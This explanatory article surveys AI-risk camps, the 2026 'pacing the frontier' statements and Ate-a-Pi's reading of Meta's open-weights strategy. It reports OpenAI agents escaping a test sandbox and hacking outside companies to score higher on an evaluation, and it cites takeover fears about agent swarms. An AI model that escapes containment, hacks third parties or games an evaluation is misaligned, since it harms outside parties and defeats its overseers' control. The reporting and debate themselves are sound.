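# Ate-a-Pi (@8teAPi) on AI Risk, Doomerism and Accelerationism

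## The account and the terms of the AI risk dispute

Ate-a-Pi (@8teAPi) is an account on X, formerly Twitter, that comments on AI companies and AI progress. Other people have written little about it. The earliest mention concerns LK-99, a material that South Korean researchers had said could carry electricity without resistance at room temperature. According to Know Your Meme's *LK-99 / Room-Temperature Superconductor* (2023), an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, @8teAPi posted a summary of the excitement over LK-99 on 31 July 2023, focusing on Iris, a soil scientist who was trying to reproduce the result in a kitchen. The other mention is in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running commentary on AI. He praised Ate-a-Pi's write-up of an interview with Mark Zuckerberg and disputed parts of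 its account of Meta's strategy.

Neither of them put Ate-a-Pi in a camp. Readers on X may well want to, because much of the argument about AI there relies on names for camps, which have connotations beyond their definitions.

### The labels

The argument is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think an AI system much more capable than people could cause this, through misuse or because it pursues aims its makers never intended. Others regard the idea as science fiction. The worry is decades old but reached a mass audience only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

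A *doomer* is someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The word is informal and often hostile, and most people called doomers did not choose the label. Internet users used it for pessimists about oil and the climate before applying it to AI. Nate Soares holds one of the clearest versions of the view. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes him in July 2026 describing experts as split between a 2–20% chance and a 90%-plus chance that AI destroys civilisation. Soares adds that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed like that about it.

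*Effective altruism*, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The name dates from 2011, when the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord were building charities in Oxford around the idea. Part of the movement gives priority to AI risk, which is why people on X often use "EA" and "doomer" interchangeably. A commenter in *Mo Putera's Shortform*, a thread on the rationality forum LessWrong, calls EA's link to AI risk a fairly contingent fact of history, because LessWrong, where AI risk was already a major concern, happened to be one of the three communities EA grew out of.

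*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its name is a jab at effective altruism (EA). Its supporters want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Its best-known proponent is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted anonymously as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a forum post responding to the Forbes article, describes e/acc as an irreverent "Twitter meme movement" that opposes attempts to regulate AI.

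The two movements are closer in philosophy than their quarrels suggest. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, also on LessWrong, passes on a friend's reading of the e/acc manifesto, which is that humanity is not special and that more consciousness in the universe is good whether or not humans are preserved. The friend argues that effective altruists who are utilitarians, and so judge actions by the total well-being they produce, more or less have to accept this too. The remark is second-hand and fairly casual, but the logic holds for anyone who counts well-being without caring whose it is.

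*Techno-optimism* is the broader belief that technology is the main source of human progress. Its most quoted statement is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. A techno-optimist can reject that conclusion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with that forecast, but its main demand is that AI companies slow down.

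### From a pause to pacing

In this debate, a *pause* is a deliberate halt to training more capable AI systems. The standard reference is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published in March 2023. The letter, which Elon Musk signed, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

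Extinction was only one of the letter's concerns. In the copy that Longterm Wiki hosts, the signatories ask about propaganda and job automation before "loss of control of our civilization". They also say that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not be the ones to decide.

The labs kept training. In October 2025 the institute made a narrower and harsher demand, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people in every area. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

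In 2026 the pressure started coming from inside the companies, and the request changed. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "a leading proponent of AI acceleration". Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and later said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

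A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories say their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would not. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier AI development as a whole.

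They asked for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also stresses that the text does not call for a stop or a pause.

Mowshowitz thinks this wording made the letter possible, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad things were or whether it was time to act. The comments he collects support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one. A third OpenAI signatory, who posts as @viemccoy, opposes stopping, looks forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences, and offers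 an apology of sorts to "my accelerationist followers".

The signatories make up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a rough count by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz reproduces. The count uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Soares found the statement too soft. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but objected to the phrase "security measures". He thinks that no human security measure would hold once AI systems were seriously improving themselves, and that the phrase makes the problem sound like an ordinary engineering job.

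Amodei took up the theme in September. Pacing, as he defines it, means that companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. He had thought the 2023 pause proposal made little sense, because he could not see what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

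Two developments changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which suggested to him that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He now argues that researchers could use an extra year or two.

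In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt this. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

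Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic, on its own initiative, delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on improving its successors.

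A six-week delay to a training run looks a lot like a small pause. It differs from the 2023 proposal in that one company chose it, for a stated purpose, and expects to carry on afterwards. Some positions fall in between. Mowshowitz, for example, would require any lab that fails safety tests to halt frontier training until it passes, while the others could continue.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei's November essay asserts, without arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. Anthropic's strategy depends on that assertion. The company builds frontier models partly so that its safety practices will spread to competitors, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. If the practices that spread are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are, spreading them doesn't justify the acceleration.

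### Four questions under one label

People who call someone a doomer or an accelerationist are usually making claims all at once about how soon that person expects powerful AI, how dangerous they think it will be, whether they want development slowed, and often whether they are being honest. But people combine these in ways that don't fit either label.

People's expectations about when AGI will arrive do not determine how much they worry about AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that the present kind of language model will not lead to it. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should go through a safety review before wide release, much as drugs do. These positions are consistent, because an unreliable system used by millions of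 people can do harm without being anywhere near AGI. @viemccoy, by contrast, expects superintelligence and mostly welcomes it.

Believing that AI is very dangerous does not settle how fast it should be developed, either. Mowshowitz writes about human extinction as a live possibility, yet he says that until the Hugging Face attack he would have said no to forcing labs to slow down, because the tools for doing it were poor and it was too early. He wanted governments to prepare. Amodei is hard to label for a different reason. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on in January, he dismissed the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 as often exaggerated and quasi-religious in its language, but he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than it had been in 2023.

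Effective altruists can favour faster AI. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI startup Mechanize, disagrees with most of the EA community about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. He still considers himself an effective altruist because he accepts the movement's principles and differs over empirical assumptions he considers uncertain. Someone on X called him a "sellout and traitor" for it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with the charge that their work will destroy the world, and complain that their critics have no standard argument or single text for them to answer.

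The remaining dispute is about honesty, and it is the most heated. Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, quotes Andreessen calling the inner circle of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift" funded by dark money. Andreessen also describes an outer circle of young people who believe what they hear and ruin their lives over it, and he considers them sincere but wrong.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes Amodei from the opposite side. He agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and he wants regulation. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but does not want him to set the pace. The signatories of the 2023 letter had said much the same about tech leaders in general.

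Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run is some evidence that Amodei is sincere, since he calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the figure is Anthropic's own, and he published it less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Even a real sacrifice would show only that he believes his warnings, not that they are true.

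## Ate-a-Pi's statements on AI risk, company motives and open models

No dated statement by Ate-a-Pi on doomers, effective altruism, an AI pause or e/acc has been found in other people's writing. The closest is the account's April 2024 write-up of an interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why his company gives away its AI models.

The interviewer was Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a large following among AI researchers. A Marquette University archive dates Zuckerberg and Patel's *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3* (2024) to 18 April. On the same day, Meta released two versions of its language model Llama 3 as open weights, meaning anyone could download, run and alter the trained parameters. Zuckerberg calls this open source. A much larger version, with 405 billion parameters, was still in training.

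Mowshowitz paraphrases nearly all of Ate-a-Pi's reading in his post on the interview, so the claims below are mostly in Mowshowitz's words and may omit hedges that Ate-a-Pi included.

### Whether the model is the product

Ate-a-Pi's main point was that Meta does not regard Llama as a product, because Zuckerberg had said that Meta doesn't give away its products, and it gives away Llama. Mowshowitz thought Ate-a-Pi had "nailed it" and extended the inference to the 405-billion-parameter model and later Llama models.

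The transcript that Patel published as *Mark Zuckerberg* mostly supports this. Patel asks whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop. Zuckerberg says yes, as long as it helps Meta. "We don't tend to open source our product", he says, giving Instagram's code as an example. Meta instead releases low-level infrastructure. His best example is the Open Compute Project, in which Meta published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. The industry standardised on those designs, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars. He hopes for something similar with Llama. If Meta spends tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, and outsiders work out how to run the models 10% more cheaply, Meta could save billions.

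Zuckerberg also has a defensive reason. Apple has repeatedly stopped Meta from launching features on the iPhone, and he doesn't want a handful of AI companies to have the same power over what Meta can build.

Later in the same answer, though, Zuckerberg considered a world in which the model becomes "more of the product itself". He said giving it away would then be a trickier calculation, because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He didn't think Meta was in that position yet. So Mowshowitz's summary, that Zuckerberg "never expects the AI itself to be the product", is too strong. The overstatement may be Mowshowitz's and not Ate-a-Pi's.

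Mowshowitz also concludes more broadly that people who favour open weights tend not to believe in AGI. Zuckerberg is an awkward example, because he tells Patel that Meta had concluded it must "solve general intelligence", since even a customer service chatbot has to work out what the customer wants over several steps. He expects AI to surpass people at most things eventually, but he doubts that this will happen suddenly or that the AI will have aims of its own. Intelligence seems to him separable from consciousness and agency, which would make AI a "super valuable tool". Someone who expects this kind of AGI can release its weights with few qualms.

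Zuckerberg did say Meta would withhold a model if its capabilities changed qualitatively and Meta thought releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg said the test was whether Meta could mitigate a bad behaviour, and that it was hard to list the behaviours in advance. Patel suggested writing down a threshold, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, then returned to fraud and violence, which he considered more pressing. Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg was dodging the question. He also suspected that the two of them might not differ much on which capabilities would make release unwise, and saw this as another reason to spell them out.

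The 405-billion-parameter model was expensive to train for something that may not have been a product. Mowshowitz doubted that Meta would run it widely in its own apps, since a new Facebook user is worth only about $300 to the company over a lifetime and answers from a model that size are slow and costly. He still thought it would help train Llama 4, attract researchers to Meta, and hurt competitors such as Google.

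When Meta released the 405B model in July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, in which he wrote that selling access to models is not Meta's business. This comes close to confirming Ate-a-Pi's reading. Mowshowitz had found parts of the April interview nuanced, but in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* he complained that the letter "abandons any sense of balance".

Zuckerberg was no longer so certain by July 2025, when he wrote in another essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In October 2026 CNA ran the headline *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Muse is a personal agent, and Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

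An agent like Muse is hard to separate from its underlying model. People can enjoy Instagram without caring how good its recommendation system is, but an assistant has to plan well to be any good. By Zuckerberg's 2024 reasoning, this brings Meta closer to a position where releasing the model means giving away the product.

Meta's people still talk about products first. In a 2026 interview with the newsletter Big Technology, a colleague of Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, says the company's Muse Spark model does well on the product-specific things Meta cares about most. The next part of the interview, headed "The Product Is the Value", opens with the remark that models are available. Meta therefore still distinguishes between the model and the product, as Ate-a-Pi did. Mowshowitz's inference that Meta would offer no direct competitor to other AI companies has held up much less well.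 It was doubtful even then, since Zuckerberg had begun the earlier interview by calling Meta AI the most intelligent free assistant.

### Character.AI

Ate-a-Pi also offered a business case for the release, arguing that Meta's biggest threat was Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented or imitated characters, and that open weights would undercut it. Meta sells advertisers the attention that people give to their friends, and Character.AI could threaten that business by drawing people away from Instagram to artificial friends.

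Meta was interested in this market. In September 2023 it had unveiled 28 chatbots based on celebrities, including one based on Snoop Dogg that ran role-playing games. Platformer's *How Meta is paving the way for synthetic social networks* treated the Llama 3 launch as another step in the same direction. Zuckerberg told Patel that the roughly 200 million creators on Meta's platforms don't have time to talk to all their followers, and that each creator could train an AI to do it for them.

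Mowshowitz thought the second half was backwards, because a free and better model would let Character.AI improve its characters and would also help its competitors, some of them less scrupulous. He added that Meta may have your real friends, but the AIs get more capable and "your friends stay the same".

Which of them is right depends on what made Character.AI hard to copy. If it was the company's own model, a free model of similar quality removes that advantage and lets in rivals. If it was the users and the characters they had made, a free model just lowers the company's costs. Llama's licence suggests Mowshowitz was right. Zuckerberg said Meta wanted payment from the largest companies, such as Microsoft or Amazon, if they resold the model, and Character.AI was far smaller. In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, and the remaining company said it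 would use more models built by others. Character.AI therefore did stop being a contender among leading model builders, though more because of the Google deal than because of Llama, and it could now build on free models.

### "Social debugging"

The last part of the business case concerns content moderation. According to Mowshowitz, Ate-a-Pi said that open weights allow "social debugging outside of Meta". In Ate-a-Pi's view, moderation is Meta's primary product, so having outsiders find the problems would make Meta's main job easier. Mowshowitz replied, "I think this is insane," and argued that giving everyone an AI as good as Meta's would make moderation vastly harder.

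Zuckerberg says things in the interview that help each of them. He tells Patel that Meta releases models partly so that many other people will study them and Meta can learn what they observe, which is more or less social debugging. He compares this with open-source software, which becomes more secure as more people inspect it and the improvements spread to banks, hospitals and governments.

But Zuckerberg's account of how Meta moderates relies on Meta having better AI than the people it is moderating. Meta has sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built systems to detect each. He says people don't get better at being racist, so hate speech detectors can improve faster than the behaviour they target. Governments that interfere in elections do adapt, and they return with a new technique each time Meta blocks one. Zuckerberg calls this an arms race and thinks Meta is winning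 because its systems improve faster. He likewise expects hackers with weaker AI to succeed less often against defenders with stronger AI. Meta can hardly count on that advantage if it gives everyone its best model, unless its data, staff and computing power are enough to keep it ahead.

The comparison with software has another weakness. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. Meta can correct its next model and the filters on its own sites, but it can't recall copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. Safety training is also often a thin layer over what a model knows, and anyone with the weights can remove it with further training. Patel raised a version of this problem when he asked what would happen if a future model could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed that people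 acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards.

Mowshowitz made a partial concession later in his post, although he didn't connect it to Ate-a-Pi. He thought that if open models were going to expose weaknesses in email, search and social media, it was better to find out in 2024, while the models were still limited and there was time to adjust. This is also a kind of debugging, but it tests society rather than software, and the failures may be harmful. He put the chance that releasing the 405-billion-parameter model would be directly safe at above 99%, compared with a world in which nobody ever released a model of that level, and was mainly worried about Llama 4.

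Mowshowitz agreed with much of Ate-a-Pi's explanation of Meta's behaviour and still thought that open release could become dangerous, so Ate-a-Pi's business case should not be read as an endorsement. The moderation claim comes nearest to approval, because fewer harmful posts would be good for users as well as for Meta. But it is still a claim about Meta's interests, and Ate-a-Pi could have made it without having a view on whether the weights of a much stronger model should be public.

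### The argument from raising capital

Of everything in the write-up, Ate-a-Pi's speculation about money has the most to do with the wider dispute over AI risk. Zuckerberg expected slower progress than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did. Perhaps, Ate-a-Pi suggested, he was being realistic because Meta doesn't need to raise capital, while others hype in order to raise it. Filled out, the argument runs like this:

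1. OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies depend on outside investors.
2. Investors pay more if they expect enormous gains in capability, so the leaders of these companies have a reason to predict them.
3. Meta pays for its AI out of its own profits, so Zuckerberg has no such reason.
4. Zuckerberg's forecast is therefore the more realistic one.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A forecast is evidence to the extent that the forecaster is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose Sam Altman would predict big jumps in capability with 90% probability whether or not they were coming. His prediction then shouldn't change your opinion. To move towards Zuckerberg's view, you would need a reason to think the prediction is wrong, such as a technical obstacle, and not just a motive for making it.

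Mowshowitz accepted that the need for money matters "on the margin", but in both directions, since Zuckerberg would be delighted if Altman and Amodei found it harder to raise money. A chief executive who is giving away a model that competitors want to charge for has a strong reason to say that models will not be decisive. Mowshowitz also thought the disagreement was real. He wrote that the people who expected big jumps might turn out to be bluffing, but he was confident that they "think their hand is good".

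Zuckerberg gave Patel reasons to expect slower progress that can be checked without knowing his motives, and the main one was electricity. Data centres in 2024 typically drew 50 to 100 megawatts, and a big one perhaps 150. Nobody had yet built one that drew a gigawatt, about the output of a sizeable nuclear power plant, and permits for power stations and transmission lines take years. When Patel asked whether a trillion dollars would solve the problem, Zuckerberg thought the limit was time, not money. He said Meta would probably have built bigger clusters already if it could have got the energy. The energy limit fits Ate-a-Pi's premise that Meta was not short of capital, and it is a far better argument for slower progress than that premise.

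In 2024 the labs had a motive to predict dramatic progress, but that progress came, which counts against dismissing their forecasts as salesmanship. In August 2026, for example, the technology newsletter Platformer mentioned almost in passing that Anthropic had reported substantial progress by an unreleased model on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

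The argument has less force on the question of whether AI is dangerous. Ate-a-Pi's speculation, as Mowshowitz reports it, was about hype, and a prediction that AI will be powerful is a more natural pitch to investors than a prediction that it may kill everyone. A cynic can answer that warning about AI also advertises its power, but such warnings invite regulation and give customers and recruits a reason to stay away. The argument also doesn't apply to people with no stake in an AI company, such as Soares and Marcus. Non-profits like the one Soares works for raise money from donors who share their fears, so their motives aren't perfectly clean, but those donors aren't buying a share of future profits from AI.

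Premise 3 has also weakened since 2024, because Meta now raises large sums for AI from the capital markets. In October 2025 it moved a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana into a joint venture 80% owned by funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. At the end of that month it sold $30 billion of bonds. Meta still has less incentive to exaggerate than OpenAI, because it remained very profitable and lenders mainly want to be repaid, whereas a start-up's investors are investing in a vision of the future.

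Zuckerberg's forecasts grew bolder over the same period. In 2024 he said that he did not think "the runaway case is a particularly likely one". On 10 August 2026 he published an essay about superintelligence, which he now places a few years away, according to Daly's summary in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. Daly, a consultant who helps companies to adopt AI, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". This is the argument Ate-a-Pi made to flatter Zuckerberg, now used against him, and it has the same flaw. Zuckerberg may have raised his forecast to justify the spending, but he may also have raised it because AI had obviously improved enormously in two years.

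Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* also addresses the question of sincerity. Zuckerberg is surprised that the talk of many AI developers is "so filled with doom", and doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. Amodei's answer is that others will build it anyway, and that a careful company at the front can influence how they do so. Some of his critics find that answer self-serving, but it explains how he could be building AI without lying about the danger.

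In the essay, Zuckerberg also objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He had told Patel much the same in 2024, when Meta was funding its AI from its own profits. He said then that the prospect of an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than everyone else kept him up at night. Meta's borrowing can't explain this view, because he held it before the borrowing began.
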